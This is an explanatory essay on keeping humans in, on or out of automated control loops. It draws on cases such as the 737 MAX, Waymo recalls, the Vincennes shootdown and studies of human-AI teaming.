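# Keeping a human in the control loop or taking the human out: what each gains and loses

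## What it means to be in, on or out of the control loop

Many machines act without a person moving their parts. Autopilots hold an aircraft on course, pumps dose hospital patients, trading programs buy and sell shares, and AI agents (programs in which a language model operates other software) edit code and send messages. The designers of such a system have to decide what part a person plays in it. Engineers say a human is in the loop if the system waits for a person's decision before it acts, on the loop if it acts while a person watches, and out of the loop if it acts with nobody able to step in. The choice is hard because people make mistakes, get frightened or angry, take time, lose contact and sometimes freeze, while a machine working alone has its own weaknesses, often the reverse of the human ones.

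A control loop is the repeating cycle in which a system senses its situation, decides, acts, and senses the result. A room thermostat is a simple example. It measures the temperature, compares the reading with the setting, switches the heating on if the room is too cold, and measures again. The second measurement closes the loop because it picks up the effect of the heating and determines what the thermostat does next. A timer that runs the boiler from six to eight every morning has no such loop, so it would keep heating the house through a warm spell.

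A car's cruise control has the same structure with more at stake. The driver sets a speed, and the system keeps measuring the car's actual speed, adding power when a hill slows the car and reducing it on the way down. The driver decides none of these corrections, though she can cancel them all by touching the brake. She still steers with her own eyes and hands, so she remains part of the steering loop. The car therefore has two loops with the driver in a different position in each, and whether "the human" is in "the loop" depends on which loop is meant.

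### Who can start an action and who can stop it

A human is in the loop when the system does not take an action until a person decides on it or approves it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or change what it does. A human is out of the loop when the system acts by itself and no person can intervene while it does.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023), written for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes when each arrangement is suitable. Requiring a person's approval in advance suits separate actions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, because the person needs time to learn the state of the system and weigh the proposed action. Supervision makes more sense where human decisions may come too slowly and not every action needs approval.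 Leaving the person out may be appropriate where regular communication with an operator is impossible.

Hobbs and Li allow for some initial human guidance even when people are out of the loop. Engineers, for example, chose and tested the threshold at which an airbag inflates, but nobody can intervene between the sensor's reading and the inflation.

Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop can also depend on the time available to react, even when the equipment stays the same. Someone who needs two seconds to press a stop button is nominally on the loop but effectively out of it if the action they supervise takes a tenth of a second. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could unsettle a market before any trader can react, which would make the traders' authority meaningless. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review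 of AI agents, warn that having a takeover button does not prove effective control. They describe an agent's authority as ranging from making recommendations, to taking reversible actions with approval, to changing things directly. A single agent might do all three when it suggests a reply to a customer, waits for approval before sending it, and files the correspondence without asking, so the labels fit particular actions much better than whole machines.

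### The four stages of a task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so a person can be in the loop at one stage and out of it at another.

In a car with a collision warning, sensors gather the information, a computer works out that the car is closing too fast on the one in front, and the driver decides to brake and does so. Automatic emergency braking uses much the same sensors and analysis, but the computer also decides to brake and applies the brakes. The driver has lost the third and fourth stages, deciding and acting, and had little part in the first two even with the warning system. The surgical robots that Cummings (2014) described in *Man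 versus Machine or Man + Machine?* were a form of remote control. The surgeon guided the instruments throughout, and the machine helped only in carrying out her movements.

The division matters most where the person makes the final decision but does little else. Suppose software collects a loan applicant's records and scores them, and a bank officer approves or rejects the loan. The officer is in the loop by any ordinary definition, since no loan goes out without her approval. But she is out of the loop while the records are gathered and analyzed, and if the software missed a source of income, her approval does not correct the omission. Two people can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the bank "has a human in the loop", because one is considering only the final decision and the other is considering the stages before it.

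### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary comes from engineering, and Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to shape it. His history of the field, *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), divides the years from 1940 to 1985 into three phases. Researchers first worked on displays and controls. They then adapted models from systems engineering to describe the entire closed loop of communication, decision and control, with the human operator inside it. In the last phase they turned to computers that could help the operator decide or carry out the decision. In the middle phase, being "in the loop" meant being a component that takes in a signal and gives out a correction, much like a thermostat. Cummings reports that many controls engineers still regard the human as a mere disturbance that good design should remove.

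Computers changed the operator's place in the control loop. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank wrote a report on remotely operated machines for undersea work. Nobody knew how to build fully autonomous robots for such work, so they recommended giving the computer a modest share of the task and leaving planning and the higher decisions to people. Sheridan called this supervisory control. In his strict definition, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Supervisory control*, one or more people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer "itself closes an autonomous control loop". The person's own loop runs around the computer's. In *Humanwashing*, a critique of the whole vocabulary, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think that Sheridan's drawing of this arrangement may be one of the earliest to show such a loop.

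Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists six functions of a supervisor: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Planning and programming come before the machine runs, and much of the learning comes afterwards. When a system leaves people out of the loop while it acts, they no longer monitor, diagnose or intervene, but they can still plan, program and learn, which is roughly the position of engineers who design airbags.

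The 1978 report also contained a scale of ten levels of automation, which is still widely used. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. At level 7 it acts and must report afterwards, at level 8 it reports only if asked, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the human altogether. The line between in the loop and on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6, because a human who doesn't respond blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 are harder to place. A person who hears about an action after it has begun is on the loop if they can still stop some of it, and out of the loop if it is already complete.

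The three-way division by who can start and who can stop an action owes much to the debate over autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that could choose and fire on targets without human intervention. Bonnie Docherty, who wrote the report, sorted weapons into those whose action a human must start, those whose action a human can stop, and those that act with no human involvement. She used these categories to decide what the law should forbid, whereas an undersea engineer in 1978 had wanted to know how to divide up work. The terms have been used for both purposes since.

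### Two meanings of "out of the loop"

These terms can also describe how aware a person is of what the automation is doing. An airline pilot who watches an autopilot is on the loop by design, because she can disconnect it at any moment. If her attention drifts and she no longer knows what the autopilot is doing, psychologists would say she is "out of the loop", even though she still has the authority to disconnect it. The "out-of-the-loop performance problem" is researchers' term for the loss of awareness and skill in a person who supervises automation and must suddenly take over.

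Wilson and colleagues explain the confusion by separating a control loop from an information loop. A control loop carries instructions back to the machine. An information loop keeps a person informed. An office worker who asks a colleague to keep her in the loop wants to know what is going on and does not normally expect to act. Wilson and colleagues think Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris chiefly meant the information loop in their influential 1995 paper on out-of-the-loop performance.

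A person can have information without control, or control without information. Flight controllers on Earth may follow every reading from a spacecraft landing on Mars, but radio signals take minutes to cross the distance, so the landing is over before any command they send could affect it. An inattentive pilot has control but lacks information. These problems need different remedies. Better displays and regular practice may help the pilot but don't help the controllers. Adding an "approve" button gives a person authority, but she may still have no idea what she is approving.

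Wilson and colleagues want people to stop applying the loop metaphor to most deployed AI decision systems. In a robot, instructions go to the motors and their effects come back through the sensors. A system that scores applications draws its information from many places, and its decisions do not routinely flow back to them, so there is no loop for a human to be in. They use "humanwashing" for the habit of mentioning a human in the loop to suggest safety, without showing what that human does or whether it helps. They seem right that the term is vague, since one typical definition they cite requires only human input "at some level". But the distinction still holds without the metaphor, because it is still clear whether a clerk must approve a refusal before the letter goes out.

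### High automation with high human control

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) makes a different criticism of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The ten levels run along a single line, so each step towards automation is a step away from human control, and the familiar levels for self-driving cars follow the same pattern. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, considers this trade-off unnecessary and replaces the line with a chart that has automation on one axis and human control on the other. Bicycles and pianos have high control and low automation. Airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers have high automation and low control, since they leave no time for a human to intervene. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines have little of either. Shneiderman often, though not always, wants designers to aim for high levels of both.

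A phone camera combines high automation with high human control. It sets the aperture, focuses and compensates for shaking hands, while the user previews the picture, decides when to take it, and can touch the screen if the camera has focused on a bush instead of the person behind it. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Ben Shneiderman also works through all four combinations of high and low automation and control for pain relief after surgery. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control. A machine that picks the dose from body sensors adds automation, but no sensor measures the pain that the patient feels. A trigger in the patient's hand adds control, but needs an interlock that prevents overdose by enforcing six to ten minutes between doses and capping the total over one to four hours. Shneiderman prefers a design that keeps the trigger,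 uses sensors and machine learning to fit the dose to the patient, and connects hundreds of such devices to a hospital control centre that watches for failures.

Shneiderman sees both too much human control and too much automation as dangers. He approves, for example, of an interlock that stops aircraft from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

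Shneiderman's objection works well against the idea that every advance in automation takes some control from the user. It is less clear that it removes the trade-off between automation and control. The camera's owner controls the subject, the moment and the result, but the camera sets the aperture unless she asks to. Her control is over goals and limits. For any single action, a system still either waits for a person or acts without one, and an airbag has to act without one. Shneiderman accepts this when he puts airbags in the corner of his chart for high automation and low human control. *Human-controllable AI* takes a stricter view of the same chart and treats that combination as a problem in itself. That judgment is hard to apply to a pacemaker, which is meant to work without waiting for a person. The chart also has no units. Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy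 as future work, so for now placing a product on the chart is a matter of judgment.

### Five weaknesses and what replaces them

The older way to choose between person and machine was to list what each does better. A committee of the US National Research Council drew up such a list in 1951, ahead of a national air traffic control system. The committee judged machines better on speed and consistency, and people better at coping with variation and noise. Cummings notes that critics say the list encourages engineers to look for places where a machine can replace a weaker human and leave everything else unchanged. This goes wrong because, as Parasuraman and colleagues put it, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A slow person delays bad actions as well as good ones, so removing her removes both delays. The same holds for the other human weaknesses. The right-hand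 column below gives what tends to appear once the person is gone, though careful design can prevent some of it.

| Weakness | With a person in the loop | With the person removed |
|---|---|---|
| Error | People make scattered mistakes, each in their own way | One fault can make many copies of the system fail together (a common-cause failure) |
| Emotion | Fear or anger clouds judgment | No pity or conscience holds an action back |
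| Delay | The decision comes too late | A wrong action runs on faster than anyone can stop it |
| Disruption | The operator falls ill or the link fails, and no decision arrives | The system carries on alone, even when someone feeds it false signals |
| Freezing | A person under shock does nothing | The machine halts, or hands back control, when it meets a situation outside its design |

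## Error: scattered human mistakes and shared machine faults

Engineers who assess the risk of a nuclear power station must estimate how likely human error is, because an operator who misreads an alarm can do as much harm as a failed pump. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 2005; NUREG/CR-6883), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets out one way to do this. SPAR-H splits a task into diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do about it) and action (doing it). Its base rates for ordinary conditions are one error in 100 diagnoses (0.01) and one in 1,000 actions (0.001).

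The base rates assume ordinary conditions, so for an emergency the analyst multiplies each one by factors for available time, stress, complexity, training, written procedures, the design of the controls, fitness for duty, and how well the organisation runs its work. For a diagnosis, barely adequate time multiplies the rate by 10. High stress or moderate complexity multiplies it by 2, and extreme stress or high complexity by 5. Some factors can lower the rate. Extra time, for example, multiplies it by 0.1. If there is not enough time to do the task at all, the probability of failure is 1.

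Take a control-room crew who see the water level in a vessel falling and have to work out which valve has stuck open. They have barely enough time (×10), they are under high stress (×2), and the problem is moderately complex (×2). The multipliers come to 40, which would give an error probability of 0.4. But SPAR-H requires a correction when three or more factors are adverse, because a long enough string of multipliers would push the "probability" above 1. With N for the base rate and M for the combined multiplier, the corrected figure is

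N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1) = 0.4 / 1.39 ≈ 0.29.

Once the crew have found the valve, closing it is an action under high stress, so its error probability is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. The analyst adds the two parts and gets about 0.29, compared with 0.011 for the same task on a quiet day. If the crew had extra time and everything else stayed the same, the total would fall to 0.006.

The second digit in these results means little, because the base rates and multipliers rest largely on older methods and expert judgment. A later NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, models human actions in more detail, with separate failures of detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. SPAR-H does show how much the conditions matter. The crew in the example is about 26 times more likely to fail in the emergency than on the quiet day, so a claim that people get some task wrong "1% of the time"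 is not much use unless it describes the circumstances.

### Ten errors or ten thousand

An error rate also does not measure whether errors occur separately or together. Suppose 10,000 operators each perform one action, independently, with an error probability of 0.001. On average ten of them will err, with a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) of about 3.2. More than 20 will err in fewer than two of every 1,000 repetitions of this scenario.

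Now suppose 10,000 copies of one program replace the operators. The program has a fault, and each trial has a 0.001 probability of triggering it in every copy. The average is still ten errors per trial, but in 999 trials out of 1,000 there are no errors, and in the other all 10,000 copies fail together, a common-cause failure. The standard deviation is now 316, a hundred times larger than with the operators.

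If the harm from each error simply adds up, the two arrangements are equally harmful in the long run, but often it doesn't. A hospital can find and treat ten patients who received the wrong dose in a day, but it doesn't have the staff to treat ten thousand. The shared fault is also harder to notice in advance. If the trial is repeated daily, the human workforce makes around 3,650 errors in a year, and its managers come to know those errors well. The fleet of programs has a 69% chance of running for the same year without a failure, so a first year without one is weak evidence that the fault isn't there.

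The shared fault has one advantage in that engineers can repair it once and copy the repair everywhere, which they can't do with 10,000 people.

The example makes people look somewhat better than they are, because their errors are not entirely independent. A misprint in a dosage table can mislead every nurse who uses it. SPAR-H accounts for one form of dependence, in which one failure makes the next more likely, for example because the same crew performs both tasks close together with no new information. At its "high dependence" level, an error probability P rises to (1 + P)/2 once the earlier task has failed, so 0.001 becomes about 0.5. Even a weak correlation has a large effect across a big group. If the correlation between any two operators' errors is r, the variance of the total number of errors is n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of operators and p is each operator's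 error probability. With 10,000 operators, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 32. That is still about a tenth of the figure for the shared fault, but it shows that human errors are scattered only to a degree, which depends on keeping people's training, instructions and information at least partly separate.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Software faults seldom strike every copy at once, because each copy usually needs its own trigger. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a flight-control program called MCAS, which moved the tail surface to push the nose down if the aircraft seemed to be pitching up too steeply. MCAS read the angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. When that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the false reading continued, MCAS started again five seconds later. Lion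 Air Flight 610 crashed this way in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 157.

Every MAX had the same logic, so a bad sensor on any of them could start the same sequence. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the uncorrected software could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, according to the 2020 final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. After the second crash, regulators grounded the whole fleet of nearly 400 aircraft, whereas a dangerous habit in one pilot would have led them to ground only that pilot.

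The Lion Air aircraft had flown with the same faulty sensor the day before. The crew on that flight, who had an off-duty pilot with them in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta by hand. The next crew had the same false reading but did not find that solution. Airlines would prefer every crew to respond equally well, but in this case the variation between crews saved one planeload of passengers. MCAS responded to the false reading in the same way on both flights.

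The MCAS error was also a human one, since people at Boeing decided to rely on one sensor. Taking the operator out of a control loop leaves the designers' mistakes in it, and software reproduces them in every unit.

Boeing repaired MCAS by making it compare both sensors and stay off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. A second sensor helps much less if it fails for the same reasons as the first. If each fails on one flight in 1,000, independently, both will fail together on one flight in a million. If a tenth of the failures have a cause that affects both, such as icing or a bad maintenance routine, both will fail together on about one flight in 10,000. Writing the software twice has the same limitation. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions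 of one program, then ran them all on a million test cases. The programmers had trouble with the same parts of the problem, and different versions failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their faults were independent.

### Waymo's crash record and its recalls

Fleets of driverless taxis have a low average error rate but also shared faults. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas. Up to June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or a difference of 841 crashes over the whole distance. The reduction was 95% for crashes with serious injuries or deaths, but only 48% for rear-end injury crashes, perhaps because a careful driver can do little about being hit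 from behind.

This is the company's own analysis, and it raises the human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, used a different measure and an earlier period. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reported that the institute found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, although the driverless cars had a higher rate than human drivers in Austin.

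The recalls, by contrast, involve software shared across cars. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), concerns software that Waymo released on August 20, 2025 and replaced on November 5. One car running it slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because the cars might enter flooded roads, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

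On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area also drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The recall covered 3,871 systems, and Waymo reported that all of them had the defect. Seven human drivers might follow one another into a closed lane too, but that would not show that several thousand other drivers had the same defect.

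Waymo began sending corrected software to its 3,871 driverless cars on June 16, and all of them had it by June 29, much faster than that many human drivers could be retrained. But 11 more incidents in closed lanes followed between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. Two recalls followed, one for closed lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Each appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, Waymo still had no remedy for one of them.

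None of this cancels the crash figures. A software recall covers every vehicle that shares the fault, which can be hundreds of times the number of incidents. Waymo's cars are estimated to have avoided 841 injury crashes. A single shared failure would offset that only if nearly one in five cars in the present fleet injured someone, and no recorded recall has involved anything close to that. However, the human crash figures used for comparison exclude freeways, so the comparison does not cover the roads where the closed-lane incidents happened. Also, a low crash rate over 271 million miles is evidence about the conditions the cars met in those miles, but much weaker evidence about a rare condition that every car would handle badly in the same way.

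### When a person and a machine can correct each other

If people err separately and machines err together, an obvious hope is that each will catch the other's mistakes. Whether they can depends on which cases each gets wrong. Suppose a machine answers 90 of 100 cases correctly and a person answers 80, and that their errors are unrelated. On average the cases divide like this:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
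|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 72 | 18 |
| Machine wrong | 8 | 2 |

The person and the machine disagree on 26 cases, and the machine is right in 18 of them. If the person could always tell which of them was right, the pair would get 98 cases right, missing only the two that both get wrong. If she always insists on her own answer, the pair gets 80 right. If she overrides the machine in half of the disagreements, picked at random, she corrects four errors but replaces nine correct answers with wrong ones. The pair then gets 85 right, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the machine would. To beat the machine, she has to correct more answers than she makes wrong, so she needs some way to tell the 8 cases where she is right from the 18 where the machine is.

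The more the person's errors overlap with the machine's, the fewer of the machine's errors she can correct. If she gets every case wrong that the machine does, the top right-hand cell becomes 10, the bottom left-hand cell becomes zero, and the pair cannot score above 90, however good her judgment. A less accurate person who makes mistakes on different cases could therefore be a more useful check than a more accurate one who finds the same cases hard as the machine does.

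Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of this. A combination beats both of its members only if at least one of them can recognise and correct the other's errors. They also analysed seven clinical case studies and found a "dominance trap", in which a machine's much better performance discourages the person from correcting it at all. (Reviewers can also start approving by habit.) But they found that a combination can still beat both members when people rely too much on the machine, as long as the two tend to make different errors.

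A software glitch in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see whether people do this at work. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 a program has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 and flagged the highest-risk cases as mandatory, which means a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that faulty database queries had returned zeros for parts of families' histories, making some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

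The workers sent 66% of all flagged cases for investigation, but only 57% of those the program had flagged by mistake. They were better at spotting risk that the program had missed. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. The results of later visits supported these choices. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the visited families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other visited families in the same score range.

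This finding has limits. The workers still went along with most of the mistaken flags, though "mistaken" only means that the corrected score would not have triggered a flag, and the county investigated around 45% of all calls anyway. Outside the highest band, they also did not clearly recognise scores that were too high. Still, the result fits the table above quite well. The workers had heard the call and could open the original records, so the zeros that distorted the program's scores did not mislead them. A loan officer who sees only a finished score lacks that information. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these workers had learned the job before the program existed, and that people hired later may not do as well.

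Across many experiments, the record is less favourable. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation so that experiments with different scoring could be combined. On this scale, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), combinations did worse than the better of the two on tasks that required a decision and better on tasks that required creating something. They outperformed both when the person was stronger, and usually did worse than the AI when the AI was stronger. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction, so the problem may have been fading.

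The shortfall has not faded so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the numbers. From 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review, they found that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular workplace. The better of the two is also a demanding standard because it is chosen after the results are in, while a hospital deciding today whether to rely on its doctors or its software may not know which is better.

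In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although this finding was exploratory and the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which re-examined the papers behind the 2024 review, tentatively links better results to telling people afterwards whether they had been right. It also notes that gains are well documented when a person and an AI judge separately and a formula combines their answers. This makes sense if the problem is overlapping errors, since a person who sees the machine's answer first is likely to repeat some of its mistakes.

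*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that did divide the work between radiologists and an AI system. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their X-rays. In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, the AI sorted examinations into those for one radiologist and those for two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, so the extra detections did not come from calling more women back.

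Cancers found between screenings, which either should have been caught at screening or grew quickly afterwards, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. That 12% difference could easily be chance, but the trial was designed to show that the new method was not appreciably worse, and it did. Detection improved for invasive cancers but not for the earliest, contained kind.

The trial is good evidence that radiologists with this AI do better than radiologists without it. It had no group in which the AI read the images alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists were correcting the AI's errors or making its results worse.

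## Emotion: clouded judgment and missing conscience

The SPAR-H method treats stress as a number that multiplies a person's error rate. Fear and anger also affect which errors people make. A frightened person focuses on whatever seems most dangerous and notices less of everything else. Once she has decided what the danger is, she readily notices evidence that fits and tends to discount or misread the rest. Anger adds a wish to strike back. These habits save time when the first guess is right, but when it is wrong, they can make a person more certain of it as the evidence against it accumulates.

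### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Its route to Dubai took it towards the ship. Seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing about 290 people.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. His report, published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), is unusually good evidence about judgment under stress. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded what its radar detected, so the investigators could compare those recordings with what the crew remembered and with the report the ship sent later that day.

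| | Ship's recordings | Ship's report that day |
|---|---|---|
| Identity signal | Only a code in Mode III, which all aircraft can use | Also a code in Mode II, which the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude near missile launch | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| Direction | Climbing throughout | Descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |

The trouble began when an operator pointed his identification equipment at the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas. The equipment did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he left it aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, whose identity signal carried unusually far in that day's atmosphere. He announced an F-14. The crew had reason to expect one because Iran had recently moved F-14s to the airport and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday.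 One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the aircraft remained labeled an F-14.

In the last half-minute before the decision to fire, the crew member who relayed tactical information began calling out that the aircraft was losing height. By the end he was reportedly yelling. His own display would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence had the same figures on his console but passed the false report on without checking them. Rogers relied on large screens that could not show altitude. He had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes, during which he was also dealing with the gunboats, a jammed gun, and a turn so sharp that books and equipment fell from the desks.

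Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap between the recordings and the testimony. They attributed the gap to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit a story he already believes.

Some invented numbers show how much damage this can do. Suppose an operator thinks there is an 80% chance that an aircraft is attacking, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that a steady climb is five times as likely from an airliner as from an attacker. Seeing the climb on radar should cut the odds to 4 to 5, or about a 44% chance. If he ignores the climb, he stays at 80%. If he misreads it as a dive, and a dive is five times as likely from an attacker as from an airliner, the odds rise to 20 to 1, or about 95%.

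It is less clear how much of the disaster was due to emotion. The inquiry concluded that stress "may have played a major role", but it also considered that the crew member may have read out distances which others took for altitudes, or mixed up the two on his display. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last false altitude report may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He gave more weight to facts the crew had right: the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship during a battle, and did not answer repeated warnings.

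The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same airliner. Its captain saw an altitude of 11,000 feet, judged the aircraft was no threat, and turned his attention elsewhere. This suggests a calmer crew could have read the data correctly, though the comparison is not quite fair because the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the airliner was not flying towards it.

Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. However, Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft. A program feels no fear, but one written to fire on any unidentified aircraft that left a military airfield, came within ten miles and did not respond to warnings would also have shot down Flight 655.

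### Arkin's argument for robots without fear or anger

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin uses the Vincennes as an example of a mistake that machines need not make. He argues that a robot can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, because it doesn't have to protect itself, and that it can avoid scenario fulfillment and the fear and anger that lead soldiers to commit crimes. He also expects robots to have better sensors than soldiers and to combine information from more sources before firing. Robots serving alongside soldiers could report abuses, and their presence might deter some. Arkin argues that robots could obey the laws of war better than people do, though not perfectly.

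The point about self-protection seems to me the most persuasive part of this, as long as "self" means the robot. A soldier at a checkpoint who waits to see whether an approaching car contains a family may die if it contains a bomb, while a robot can wait because an army can replace it. But a robot that defends a ship or a platoon is protecting people, and waiting much longer than they could would endanger them.

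As evidence about soldiers, Arkin cites a US Army survey, the fourth by its Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV). The Army's summary, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), reports that the team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report this as those with low levels.

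Arkin lists the answers on attitudes as well:

| Survey answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Seventeen percent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information.

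These figures are bad enough to make Arkin's question serious, but they are weaker evidence that anger was the cause. The angriest soldiers may also have seen the heaviest fighting, which would have given them more chances to do harm and more reasons to be angry. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, studied one Army brigade in Iraq and found that the frequency and intensity of combat were the best predictors of unethical conduct. Post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it once they controlled for combat.

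They also tested a much cheaper remedy than building robots, in which officers led their own troops through 60 to 90 minutes of discussion based on clips from war films such as *Platoon*. Before the training, 54 of 397 soldiers (13.6%) reported unnecessarily damaging or destroying property. About three months afterwards, 21 of 421 (5.0%) did. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36% to 59%. The researchers surveyed different soldiers each time and had no untrained group for comparison, so quieter conditions may explain part of the drop, and the training may have taught some soldiers which answers to give. Even so, the case for replacing soldiers with robots should rest on a comparison with well-trained soldiers, and the MHAT IV sample does not represent them.

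The survey contains no information about robots, the other half of Arkin's comparison. He acknowledged that engineers still had to turn the laws of war into rules a machine could apply and find a reliable way to tell fighters from civilians, and that it was too early to know whether they would succeed.

### Compassion and the reluctance to kill

Human Rights Watch drew the opposite conclusion from the same absence of emotion. Its 2012 report, *Losing Humanity*, argues that autonomous weapons would lack human qualities that protect civilians. One is the ability to understand other people's feelings. In one example, a frightened mother runs after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier may recognise her fear and the children's game, while an autonomous weapon may detect two armed people and a third running towards it. Another quality is reluctance to kill.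 A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd of their own people can't be certain that they will obey, but robots would remove that uncertainty.

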